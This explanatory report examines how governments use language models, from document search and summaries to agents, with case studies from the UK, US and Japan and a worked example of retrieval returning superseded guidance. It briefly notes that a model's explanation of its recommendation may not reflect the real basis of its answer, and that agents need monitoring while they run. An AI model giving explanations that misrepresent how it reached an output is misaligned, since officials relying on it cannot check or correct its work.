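# Large language models in government: assisting officials or deciding for them

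## What do officials use language models for, and when does help become a decision?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has been trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on LLMs. Governments now give their staff LLM tools to search files, summarise papers, draft letters and briefings, and suggest how to handle individual cases. A government assistant is a tool that a public body has built or bought and approved for its own staff. A public chatbot is open to anyone on the supplier's consumer terms.

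Much of the work officials use language models for is clerical. But officials also make determinations, which are decisions that settle someone's rights, money or obligations, and a tool that can find a document can usually write the refusal letter too. Help becomes a decision somewhere between those two tasks, when the official only signs what the tool wrote.

### What a language model does

To train a language model, developers have it predict the next word or part of a word in a stretch of text, then adjust its internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. They repeat this an enormous number of times, then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. An official using the model types a prompt, which is the request together with any attached documents. The model calculates which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the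 answer is complete.

Nothing in that loop checks whether the sentence is true. If an official asks how long people have to claim a particular benefit, "one month", "three months" and "13 weeks" all make equally good English. A model will probably give the right figure if it was common in the training text. If the rule is local, or changed last spring, the model may give a plausible but wrong figure. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Such answers tend to sound plausible, and *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a British think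 tank, adds that catching them takes knowledge of the subject. Newer models work through a problem in steps before answering, and many government assistants first fetch passages from official documents for the model to answer from (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Both help, but the model still ends by producing likely text.

Two older terms cover most of what officials do with these tools. Knowledge management is keeping, finding and reusing what an organisation has written or learned. For example, a council officer asks whether anyone has complained about a particular blocked culvert before, and gets the correspondence from 2019. Decision support is information, analysis or a recommendation that an official considers before deciding, as when the same officer gets a one-page comparison of three bids to clear the culvert and picks one. The two are hard to separate when a retrieved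 document more or less settles the matter, as it would if the 2019 correspondence contained a written promise to clear the culvert.

### One claim, seven roles

Researchers often classify AI systems by whether their part in a decision is to suggest, to take work off a person or to replace the person's judgement. Rystrøm and colleagues object that "suggesting" covers very different things to show an official, such as a single risk score and several paragraphs of text. A finer scale has seven levels: finding a document, summarising it, drafting text, sorting cases, recommending an outcome, making the determination and carrying out steps as an agent.

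In an invented example, a warehouse worker applies for sickness benefit eleven weeks after falling ill. The rules allow four weeks, or longer if the claimant had good cause for the delay. Page 41 of his 60-page file is a hospital letter showing that he was an in-patient for nine of the eleven weeks. A caseworker must allow or refuse the claim.

At the bottom of the scale, the official asks the model for the rule on late claims and for everything in the file about dates. It returns a passage from the manual and five documents. She reads the originals, though only those the search found, then makes the decision and signs it. Parlex, a British research assistant that finds speeches, questions and committee hearings in parliamentary records, works largely at this level, judging by the description in the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026).

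Next, the model condenses the 60 pages into half a page. The caseworker still chooses and signs, and she can easily open the full file, but she looks at the half page instead. Bowie (2026), in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, reports that British probation officers already use such summaries, and that the Ministry of Justice tool Justice Transcribe summarised more than 150,000 probation meetings between October 2025 and February 2026. A colleague who opens the file a year later can't check the summary against memory, as the officer who sat in the meeting can.

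The model can also draft the letter to the claimant. A decision letter needs an outcome and reasons, so the draft implies a recommendation even if nobody asked for one. The caseworker decides whether to keep the model's wording before she signs, but it is easier to approve a finished letter than to rework it.

The model sorts the morning's claims into queues before the caseworker opens any of them, and it puts this one in "probably out of time" with forty others. No official signs off on the order or the label, and the caseworker sees the claim on Thursday afternoon with the label already on it. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has a real tool of this type, Whitemail, which scans thousands of incoming letters and flags people who may be at risk of harm. A senior official who spoke to Bowie under an assumed name defended it by arguing that a false alarm does little harm and catching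 someone in crisis does a great deal of good. That seems right about false alarms, but the harm from a missed letter depends on how long an unflagged letter waits.

A recommendation proposes a result, such as refusing a claim because it is out of time and no good cause was shown. The caseworker can accept or override it, and she signs the decision. She sees the proposed outcome, a few lines of reasons and as much of the file as she opens. She should treat the reasons with caution because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, a model's explanation is not guaranteed to reflect the real basis of its answer. For example, a convincing paragraph about good cause doesn't show that the hospital letter played any part in the recommendation.

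If the office lets the output take effect without the caseworker's review, the model decides the claim, and the refusal goes out under the agency's name. People made only general choices beforehand, when they approved the system and set its rules. The caseworker sees the claim only if the claimant appeals.

An agent is a model connected to other software so that it can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Here it might write to the hospital for dates, update the record, schedule a payment and send the letter. Agents don't always have more influence than a system that makes determinations. An agent that only collects missing papers, for example, leaves the caseworker better informed. But an agent's work involves many small choices, such as how long to wait for the hospital's reply and when to treat the file as complete. Nobody approves these one by one, and the caseworker sees them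 only if she checks the log. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's outputs afterwards is not enough, and that public bodies need to be able to monitor agents and step in while they run.

### Influence before the signature

The half-page summary can change the outcome of a claim even if everything in it is correct. Suppose it gives the right dates for the illness and the claim but leaves out page 41. The caseworker applies the rule and refuses the claim, while a colleague with the whole file applies the same rule and pays it. Both were free to choose and both signed, but one line missing from the summary led to different outcomes. Summarising is four steps below the point on the scale where anyone would say that a machine had decided.

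Officials have always worked from other people's summaries, and the Institute for Government treats checking a model's work as similar to checking another official's. A model's summary can also improve a decision. A caseworker with twenty files to clear by Friday may never reach page 41, and a model that processes every page may be the only reason a hospital letter there is noticed. But a model differs from a colleague in a couple of ways. The caseworker can ask a colleague why the letter is missing from a summary and expect an answer based on what happened, whereas a model's explanation of its own output may not reflect how it was produced. Colleagues also leave out different things, while a model that tends to omit hospital letters could omit them from every file it summarises.

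Policy work has the same problem. An official who starts from a model's draft of advice to a minister may not notice that the draft puts some political principles above others. The Institute for Government warns that this can hide the trade-offs that ministers and senior officials normally ask about. The minister still makes the decision, but based on fewer considerations than the evidence contained.

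The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is testing AI on requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets the public ask for federal records, as Robles (2026) reported in November in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*. According to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the system is used throughout the process. It searches for records, identifies duplicates, helps to judge which records answer the request and proposes what to black out. Human analysts make the finer judgements at a second level of review and, according to HHS, approve every suggestion.

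In one test the system processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and applied 148,813 redactions. At five seconds each, an analyst would need about 207 hours, or five working weeks, to check them all. HHS reports that no name, personal address or identifying number was left unredacted "in the pages manually reviewed", which suggests that people read only some of the pages. The department also reports errors of under 5% in the records submitted for its review. Missed names are only one kind of mistake. A requester loses just as much when the search misses a relevant record, and an analyst at the second level would have difficulty noticing the omission.

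So a better test than the signature is whether the official has enough information and time to reach a different outcome. If she doesn't, the model has in practice made the decision, even if she signed the letter. Courts and legislatures have their own tests of what counts as a decision, which may differ from this one.

### How many officials use these tools, and for what

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, found that 64% of its member countries used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) for at least one purpose in government. The survey data cover 2023 and 2024 and leave out the United States and Germany, so the present share is probably higher. Of 36 countries, 20 used it to support staff with tasks such as drafting and search, 13 to help write policy documents, and 15 (about two in five) to generate reports or summaries that inform decisions.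 In those 15 countries, a model could affect a decision by leaving out something the official needed to know.

Figures for individual officials depend heavily on the question. ITIF's *Over 70 Percent of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) describes a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries by Public First, a research company. The survey found that 74% use AI and that most of this adoption had come in the past year, but only 18% thought that governments were using it very effectively. About 300 people in each country answered online, and more than half of the sample came from local or regional bodies.

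The polling firm Gallup found a lower figure for the United States. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports that 43% of public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year at the end of 2025, up from 28% in mid-2024 and 17% in mid-2023. Only 21% used it several times a week or more, so the 43% includes many occasional users. Among all US employees, Gallup found 53% using AI at least a few times a year by August 2026 and 32% at least a few times a week, so the public-sector figures have probably risen too.

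Some agencies are well above this. FedScoop's *Top CMS tech official says agency is shifting focus from AI usage* (2026) reports that roughly 80% of staff use AI at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main US public health insurance programmes. The agency's chief information officer, Patrick Newbold, questioned whether that number mattered.

British evidence gives some reason to share the doubt. The FDA, a trade union for civil servants, surveyed more than 2,000 managers in 2025. Bowie reports that nearly two in three had used AI, and that nine in ten of those said they used it only for basic administration, such as managing meetings. The government's own *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026) was answered by 343,961 staff. In the median organisation, 27% said that AI saved them an hour or more a week, and 76% expected it to change their job within five years.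 The share saving an hour or more was 57% in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and 22% in the Department for Work and Pensions, where staff handle claims like the warehouse worker's. Many officials use AI, but most of that use seems to be on the lower steps of the scale.

### From chatbot to agent at the US health department

HHS has moved up the scale faster than most. It first asked all employees to start using ChatGPT but to keep bank account numbers, classified information and certain trade secrets out of it, according to 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT*. It added Claude in December 2025, and the deputy secretary told staff to use either tool or to "ask both and compare the responses", according to FEDmanager's *HHS Launches Sweeping AI Strategy as FDA Rolls Out Agentic AI Tools*. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, announced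 agents for all its employees at about the same time. The department's list of AI uses for 2025 included several agents and some pilots meant to ease staff shortages, but FedScoop found that more than half of the listed uses had not moved past the pilot phase.

In June 2026 HHS asked suppliers for a short pilot of models that go beyond chat and summaries and can reason at length, handle long documents and act as agents. The pilot was for "power users", HHS's term for staff who rely on advanced functions, and would cover up to 1,000 people, with an option to grow to 10,000 (Nextgov, *HHS issues call for AI to support its 'power users'*, 2026). The formal call for bids added coding and data analysis tools and links to other software. It also set out parallel trials of several suppliers' products so that HHS could compare results before buying for the whole department (Washington Technology,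 *HHS to pit AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots*, 2026).

HHS argued that market research on paper was not enough, and that it needed to watch how power users employed the tools and in which workflows, what guardrails and administrative controls were necessary, and which features needed more work on security, privacy or record-keeping before wider use. This is a reasonable way to buy software, but it means that staff start working with agents before the department has learned from their use where the limits should be. The people who happen to be in the trial therefore partly determine where help becomes a decision.

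An agency may find it hard to withdraw a tool later. In October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was preparing a competition for a wider AI contract. In the meantime it planned to keep using Claude without competitive bidding, because it said no other product met its needs for chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, told FedScoop that HHS's notice of this plan looked like an admission of dependence (*HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, 2026).

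Human review also depends on having enough staff. HHS laid off more staff in May 2026, after earlier cuts, although its secretary had said in April that it intended to hire 12,000 people. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said in October that staff cuts made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve a model's output before it takes effect. If an office loses its caseworkers but the model keeps producing recommendations, determinations could become automatic without anyone having decided that they should.

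## How does a government assistant answer from official documents?

On its own, a language model has no access to a circular that a ministry issued last month or to an unpublished case file. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds relevant passages from a store of documents to the prompt, without changing the model. From that store, the model receives only the passages that the retrieval system selects.

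### From document to answer

Most of the steps appear in *Redbox*, the public record of an assistant that the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) ran for its staff.

First the software splits each document into passages, or chunks, often a few paragraphs long. If a split separates a rule from its exception, a later search can return the rule without the exception.

A separate, smaller model, called the embedding model, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Its developers trained it so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, even if the passages share few words. DBT used Amazon's Titan model for this step and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to write the answers.

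When an official types a request, DBT's system classifies it as a summary, a search or general chat, and routes it accordingly. For a search, the embedding model turns the question into a vector too. The software then scores the stored passages by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The software calculates q · p by multiplying each number in one vector by the matching number in the other and adding up the results; |q| and |p| are the lengths of the vectors. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. After testing, DBT's team set a minimum score of 0.65 to keep irrelevant material out. A high minimum may also exclude a relevant passage with unusual wording.

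The assistant should search only documents that the official using it may open. DBT made this easy by letting only the uploader see an uploaded document. In a shared store, every passage must carry the permissions of the document it came from. This filtering can also mislead officials. If the decisive memo is in a folder that the caseworker can't open, the assistant will answer from the remaining documents, probably without indicating that anything is missing.

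Finally, the software puts the best few passages into the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. The official can use a citation to find the passage, but the model may still have misread it. DBT told its staff to check the citations themselves.

### A real citation and a wrong answer

The warehouse worker claimed sickness benefit eleven weeks after falling ill. The caseworker asks an assistant, "How long does someone have to claim sickness benefit?" In this invented example, each vector has three numbers instead of a thousand. The question's vector is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. The store holds three passages, each with a vector of length 7.

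| Passage | Text | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff guide, 2019 (superseded) | "A person has 13 weeks to claim sickness benefit." | (6, 3, 2) | 20/21 = 0.95 |
| Notes to the claim form (current) | "The time to claim sickness benefit runs from the first day of illness." | (6, 2, 3) | 19/21 = 0.90 |
| Amending regulation, 2026 (current) | "In regulation 9, for 'thirteen weeks' substitute 'four weeks, or longer with good cause'." | (2, 3, 6) | 16/21 = 0.76 |

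For the 2019 guide, the products add up to 2×6 + 2×3 + 1×2 = 20, and dividing by 3×7 gives 0.95. All three passages score above DBT's threshold of 0.65, but in this example the system passes only the two highest-scoring ones to the model. The model answers that a claimant has 13 weeks from the first day of illness, and it cites the guide and the notes. Both documents exist and contain the words in question. The rule that applies ranked third because its drafter wrote it as an amendment and never mentioned sickness or claims.

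Eleven weeks is less than thirteen, so the caseworker treats the claim as in time and doesn't ask about good cause. This claimant probably gets the right result by luck, since his hospital letter would have given him good cause. The next claimant, who forgot to apply, gets money that the rules don't allow and may have to repay it. Clicking on the citation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the guide does give 13 weeks. The caseworker would have to check whether the guide is still in force.

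Similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not which of them is current law. A department can withdraw old guidance from the store, or tag every passage with the dates when it applied and search only the current ones. It can also pass more passages to the model, so that in this example the input would at least include the conflicting ones. The first two remedies depend on someone maintaining the store, and RAG does not remove that work.

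### Vetted documents or the open web

A department could avoid relying on an outdated document store by letting the model search the web, but it would then lose control of the sources. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, measured the drawbacks of each choice. They tested Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland website that answers the public's questions about the European Union, while its staff were reviving it for a referendum on whether to resume accession talks. The site serves citizens, but an official's assistant can find its material in the same two ways.

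The researchers had a model write 287 questions based on themes in the public debate. The system answered each question twice, once using about 670 articles that editors had approved between 2011 and 2013, and once using web searches that the model ran itself, with instructions to prefer a list of trusted sites. Five social science students with a background in European affairs made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They scored each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any source they considered unfit.

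| Result | Approved articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| At least one source flagged | 6% (16 of 262) | 35% (65 of 187) |
| Factually accurate, all evaluations | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Factually accurate, where the answer addressed the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, where the answer addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

Reviewers flagged approved articles at a lower rate than web pages, but the rates are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag an approved article only for being out of date and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. The web result is worrying by itself, because 87 of the 110 flags were for untrustworthiness. Einarsson and colleagues also found that web answers with a flagged source were not significantly worse on language, scope or freedom from hallucinations, so an official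 would have trouble spotting them from the prose.

The approved articles scored low mostly because of gaps in the archive. In 87% of the evaluations where an answer failed to address the question, the answer included a notice that the archive didn't hold enough information. This suggests that an old archive usually produces no answer, which is a safer failure than the caseworker's confident "13 weeks". But a superseded staff guide looks like a perfect answer to a question about time limits, whereas an article from 2013 doesn't look like an answer to a question about events in 2026. Government manuals are full of material like the staff guide, so the Icelandic result is probably too reassuring for officials who look up rules.

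In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the list of trusted sites from the web-search prompt, and the share of citations going to those sites fell from 21% to 12%. Asking the model to prefer good sources therefore helped only a little, and a department that wants to rule out other sites would have to block them in software. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of such blocks because a public body that picks citizens' sources exercises editorial control. That worry seems weaker for a tool that looks up benefit rules than for one that helps officials develop policy, where they may need a source that is unwelcome.

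### Redbox and DBT Assist

The British government's Redbox began as a retrieval tool. NHS England lent staff to the cross-departmental team that built the prototype. Its *Redbox Copilot* describes a pipeline that found relevant chunks of a user's documents and passed them to Claude. NHS England's main contribution was getting the answers to cite their sources correctly, which took some work on the prompts.

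The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), later ran Redbox for central government and moved towards a simpler design. In DSIT's *Redbox*, a public record from April 2025, the team describes it as the "thinnest possible wrapper" around the underlying models. Detailed built-in prompts had worked for some tasks but produced confusing answers in too many others, so users picked a version of GPT, Claude or Gemini and gave it their own instructions. The models could take in between 128,000 tokens (about 96,000 English words) and a million. Even the smallest had room for a few ordinary papers in full, so there was no need to select passages.

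A thin wrapper around a language model leaves more for the user to get right. DSIT listed as a risk that some staff skipped Redbox's document feature and used the chat like a search engine, although Redbox didn't search the internet. Their answers came from the model's training rather than from retrieved documents. Redbox also converted every upload to plain text, which could strip out headings, tables and footnotes, so a table of benefit rates might have reached the model as a run of unlabelled numbers.

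By February 2025 about 2,000 civil servants in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and No 10 were using Redbox, and the number was growing by around 150 a week. Unlike with ChatGPT, they could enter material up to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, the UK marking for routine government information that would do some damage if disclosed. Under the terms of use, they had to leave out personal data. Redbox kept what they entered on servers in the UK for 30 days, where even administrators couldn't read it. This helped confidentiality, but an inquiry a year later could see what the model had told an official only if the official had kept a copy. DBT's own version instead kept a copy of every interaction in a restricted store that approved staff could open.

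The two departments also described the tool's role in decisions differently. DSIT says there is "no decision making process integration through Redbox", although it also lists help with decision-making and policy development among the benefits. DBT says its version is integrated into the stages where officials gather and analyse information, and accepts that it may "influence and shape" the decisions that follow. DSIT was right in the narrow sense that Redbox didn't feed into any system that issues decisions, but DBT's account also covers the influence a summary can have on an official's decision.

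The Incubator for AI retired the Redbox code in December 2025. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) quotes a letter in which Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, explained the reasons to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the department's pilots had shown that AI could make offices more efficient, but that several were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". DSIT wanted its specialists to work on front-line problems in areas such as social housing and education, and on replacing old computer systems. It closed Parlex, the parliamentary research assistant, along with Redbox, but kept Extract, which digitises planning records, and Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations.

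Murray's argument fits Redbox well. If a tool adds very little to the models it runs on, there isn't much left to maintain once suppliers sell a secure version of the same thing. The argument fits Parlex less well, because much of Parlex's value lay in its collection of parliamentary records, which a general chat product doesn't include.

The UK Department for Business and Trade (DBT) took the open-source Redbox code in 2024, got it running within a month and then changed it heavily. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) explain in *From Redbox to DBT Assist* that the department renamed its version because users kept expecting the central government's Redbox. DBT Assist opens with a choice of tools instead of a blank chat box. Submissions Checker reviews draft advice to ministers, InvestLens pulls company information from internal databases, and a trade negotiation planner was in development in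 February 2026. Its citations now lead to a specific page.

A tool with one job has an advantage in retrieval because its designers know in advance which documents it should search. Dennen and Chernbumroong also quote a policy adviser who called Submissions Checker "an independent pair of eyes" that challenged the argument and evidence in a draft. They work on the tool, and one adviser's praise is weak evidence that it improves submissions. The example does show that a narrower tool can have more influence on advice than a general one, since Submissions Checker assesses whether an argument to a minister is clear enough, while Redbox only responded to instructions.

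### Gennai in Japan

Japan has put more effort into the documents. Its Digital Agency runs Gennai, an assistant shared by the whole central government. According to the Digital Agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for “Government AI GENAI”*, a trial opened to about 100,000 staff on 29 May 2026 and was to grow to around 180,000. That would be well over half of Japan's general-service national civil servants, whom Digital Today numbers at roughly 290,000. But AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026), a summary of the agency's first user survey, reports that 31.2% of 6,439 respondents used Gennai hardly or not at all.

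Staff can choose from more than 40 applications. Some are general, such as chat and translation, and others answer questions about a particular system, such as travel expenses. According to the Digital Agency's September slides, *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), the agency doesn't want answers to depend only on a model's general knowledge. It has been collecting an estimated 18 million pages or more of official material for Gennai to search, and it already offers the official gazette from May 1947 onwards. Ministries can add their own legal commentaries and manuals. The gazette contains repealed rules as well as those in force, so the caseworker's problem with the 2019 guide could occur here on a much larger scale unless the search takes account of dates.

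One of the older applications finds past answers in parliament by searching for words instead of comparing vectors. The Digital Agency's *Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026) gives the example of an official who asks whether a baby's identity card needs a photograph. The model works out several search terms, including "under one year old" as an alternative to "baby", and searches the parliamentary minutes for different combinations of them. It lists the exchanges it finds with a relevance score, such as 90%, and summarises them, reporting that only babies under one are exempt. Because officials can see which terms the model used, they can diagnose a bad search more easily than if it had compared vectors of a thousand numbers.

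On 30 October 2026 the agency released a prototype that also drafts answers. *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援 デジタル庁が源内で試行開始 来年1月の通常国会で本格提供* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes it in detail. The prototype analyses a member's question and suggests points to clarify with the member. It searches a library of past answers and briefing notes that officials have uploaded, then drafts one or more versions of the answer. It also predicts follow-up questions and looks for contradictions with earlier answers. Officials still negotiate the text with other ministries and settle the final version. The agency requires them to check every draft against the source documents and forbids them to adopt it unchanged.

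The prototype is appealing because officials work late into the night on answers. In a government survey of the budget committee sittings between 27 February and 7 April 2026, officials could, on average, start on the last of a day's answers at 18:28 and finished them all at 1:27 the next morning. The prototype can shorten only the time between those two points, and officials will spend some of the time saved checking its drafts. An official who has a fluent draft at midnight and several more to finish will find it hard to check it well.

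The agency consulted 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries while developing the prototype, and about 80% of those who answered a survey after trying it wanted to use it. This shows demand but not how often the drafts are right. The agency planned to test the quality of the output during the autumn session of parliament, before a full launch in January 2027.

Officials can also save finished answers to the library, which the prototype searches when it drafts later ones. This is usually useful, since governments want to answer the same question the same way each time. But if the checks miss a wrong figure and the answer is saved, the error becomes part of an official source. Later drafts can then repeat it with an accurate citation, and the contradiction check may flag the correct figure as inconsistent.

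One minister, Matsumoto, has described how staff used Gennai to prepare an answer for parliament. According to Digital Today, staff drafted the answer with Gennai and checked the facts, and Matsumoto reviewed and approved the result. Matsumoto found it hard to quantify how much of the preparation AI had done.

### Building, buying and depending on a supplier

A government can build an assistant, as DBT and Japan's Digital Agency did, or buy a finished product such as Microsoft Copilot. A team that builds its own can decide which documents the tool searches, how permissions work and how long to keep records. It also has to keep up with suppliers who constantly update their products, and Redbox didn't last. DSIT was due to publish a strategy in March 2026 on when to build and when to buy, but paused it so staff could renegotiate large technology contracts.

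Governments usually build their assistants on models from outside companies, as they did with Redbox, DBT's version of it and Gennai. An agency may therefore have to replace the model for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The US State Department's in-house chatbot, StateChat, was running on Claude when President Trump told agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over limits on how the military could use them. The State Department switched to OpenAI, and the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency also announced that they were dropping Anthropic, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026).

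According to an internal document cited in Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), the State Department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Staff who had set up customised assistants on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the order, to move them to another approved model. Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reports that the new model's training data stopped in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. After the switch, a diplomat who asked about a government formed in late 2024 without attaching any documents could have got an account of the previous government, whereas Claude could have given a good answer.

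Retrieval makes switching models less disruptive, because recent information comes from the documents, such as last week's cables, whichever model reads them. DBT's arrangement, with one model for the vectors and another for the writing, also lets a department replace the writing model and keep its search index. Losing the embedding model would be worse, because vectors from different models can't be compared and the software would have to process every document again. The customised assistants are harder to protect, because their instructions were written and tested on one model and another may follow them differently.

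In August a federal district judge ruled that the administration's attempts to punish and ban Anthropic were unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). By then State Department staff had been without Claude for almost six months. In October the US health department argued that Claude was the only product that met its needs.

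Foreign governments have even less control. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models because of a cybersecurity concern. Anthropic then withdrew both for everyone, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). One returned to general use at the end of the month, but the other returned only for a group of US-based organisations that the government had approved. Any ministry abroad that had moved its work to those models would have lost them overnight, though neither it nor its supplier had made that decision.

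In March 2026, the models in Gennai's chat all came from Anthropic and Amazon, which leaves Japan dependent on those two suppliers. The Digital Agency's slides describe this dependence as a problem that the system's design should address. Staff can choose between models, and the agency keeps the parts of the system loosely connected so that it can replace one without rebuilding the others. In the financial year starting in April 2027, it plans to develop a platform that can switch to a substitute if a supplier fails or pulls out.

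It has also signed contracts with five Japanese companies to test their models. According to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, officials compare answers from these and the existing models without knowing which is which, and choose the one they prefer, in rounds of testing planned for September to November. Testing substitutes before an emergency is sensible, given that State's staff had a week. But officials may prefer the better-written answer to the correct one, so someone also needs to check the answers against the documents.

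## Why do governments restrict ChatGPT and other public chatbots?

An official who has no approved assistant, or finds it slow, can paste a file into ChatGPT in a browser. The only contract covering that file is then the consumer terms the official clicked through when signing up. Most government restrictions are about where the pasted text goes next, though in the best-documented case the chatbot's output was at least as worrying.

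### Where the text goes

Suppose the caseworker wants help with page 41, the hospital letter in the warehouse worker's file, and pastes it into her own ChatGPT account. Her browser encrypts the letter and sends it to OpenAI's servers, quite possibly in another country. Encryption protects the letter in transit, but OpenAI's software has to decrypt it before the model can process it. A company that has no agreement with her department therefore holds a claimant's medical details before she has even read the answer.

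The service stores the conversation in her account so that she can return to it. Depending on the terms and her settings, the supplier may also have employees or contractors read some conversations to catch abuse or judge the quality of the answers, and may use conversations to train later models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the government and the public on cybersecurity, warned in September 2026 that a consumer service may keep what people type, or use it to improve the product, unless specific privacy controls prevent this. *Your policy is why they went around you* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the warning.

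The best-known worry about training is that a model trained on a letter that a caseworker pasted into a chatbot will reproduce it for a stranger. Researchers have extracted passages of training text from language models, but mostly passages that appeared in the training data many times. For a letter pasted only once, the risk is possible but looks small.

A stored copy is a more concrete problem, because other people can gain access to it. In March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of strangers' conversations. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. A British caseworker who deleted an upload to the public chatbot that summer could not have relied on OpenAI to erase it. The order did not cover OpenAI's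 Enterprise product, and the court lifted it that autumn.

Access by a foreign intelligence service is harder to document, but governments act on the possibility. In 2025 Norway's parliament barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from equipment that can access its systems, on the advice of the national security authority. Denmark's parliament did the same for the devices it issues, according to *Kinesisk AI-tjänst inom svensk statsförvaltning*, a written question to a minister in the Swedish Riksdag.

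Each time a caseworker pastes a claimant's details into ChatGPT, the department also loses track of what it has disclosed. Its network logs record that she visited the site, but not what she pasted or what the chatbot replied, so the department can't tell the claimant what it disclosed about him if he asks.

### What a contract changes

A business or government contract deals with several of these problems. Suppliers usually promise not to train on a business customer's text, and the customer can often choose how long to keep conversations and which region to store them in. A government can also approve a product for material with a particular marking, as the UK did with Redbox.

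A product's name is a poor guide to its terms. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a business product that some agencies have set up for their own data, while Microsoft Copilot is a public website for individuals. The two can look much alike, as the Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* points out. Australia's Department of Finance draws finer distinctions in guidance from March and April 2026, which IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes:

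| Tool | What Finance staff may enter |
|---|---|
| Public tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Unofficial information and official information that is not sensitive |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | The same |
| Copilot full licence, "web mode" | Nothing personal, sensitive, classified or protected |
| Copilot full licence, "work mode" | Sensitive and protected information too, for a registered use |

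The last two rows describe the same licence, so whether staff may enter a sensitive paper depends on one setting. Staff who want to use personal information under that licence must first assess the privacy impact and consult the privacy team. They must also confirm that the people concerned have received a notice that Finance may use AI on their information.

A contract offers less protection against foreign law. It can require an American supplier to warn the customer about a court order or to contest it, but the supplier must obey if it loses. The US government can also end a service altogether, as the State Department and Anthropic's foreign customers found in 2026. Few customers can inspect a supplier's servers, so a department mostly has to trust the supplier's promises about training and deletion.

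### Contracting documents at CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend the US government's civilian networks. Madhu Gottumukkala became its acting director in May 2025 and soon asked the agency's information office for special permission to use ChatGPT, which the department blocked for most staff. That summer he uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version and set off several automated security warnings. Sakellariadis (2026) broke the story in Politico on 27 January, citing four department officials.

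The uploads took place in early August, and the documents were marked "for official use only", according to Cyber Security News' *CISA Chief Uploaded Sensitive Documents into Public ChatGPT*. US agencies use that marking for material that is sensitive but not classified. The department reviewed whether the uploads had exposed government information.

CISA replied that Gottumukkala had permission and that his use was "short-term and limited". Gulf News' *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT* reports that the exception was part of an effort to explore AI tools. This answers the charge that he evaded the block, but permission to use a chatbot doesn't necessarily cover uploading marked documents.

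Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked about that gap in a letter of 5 February 2026. Grassley (2026) asked what scope the agency had agreed to and what Gottumukkala had done, and requested copies of every uploaded document and an unredacted copy of the review. He also wanted to know whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the files and, if not, why. Even an immediate request might have failed, because the court's order to preserve ChatGPT conversations was still in force in August 2025.

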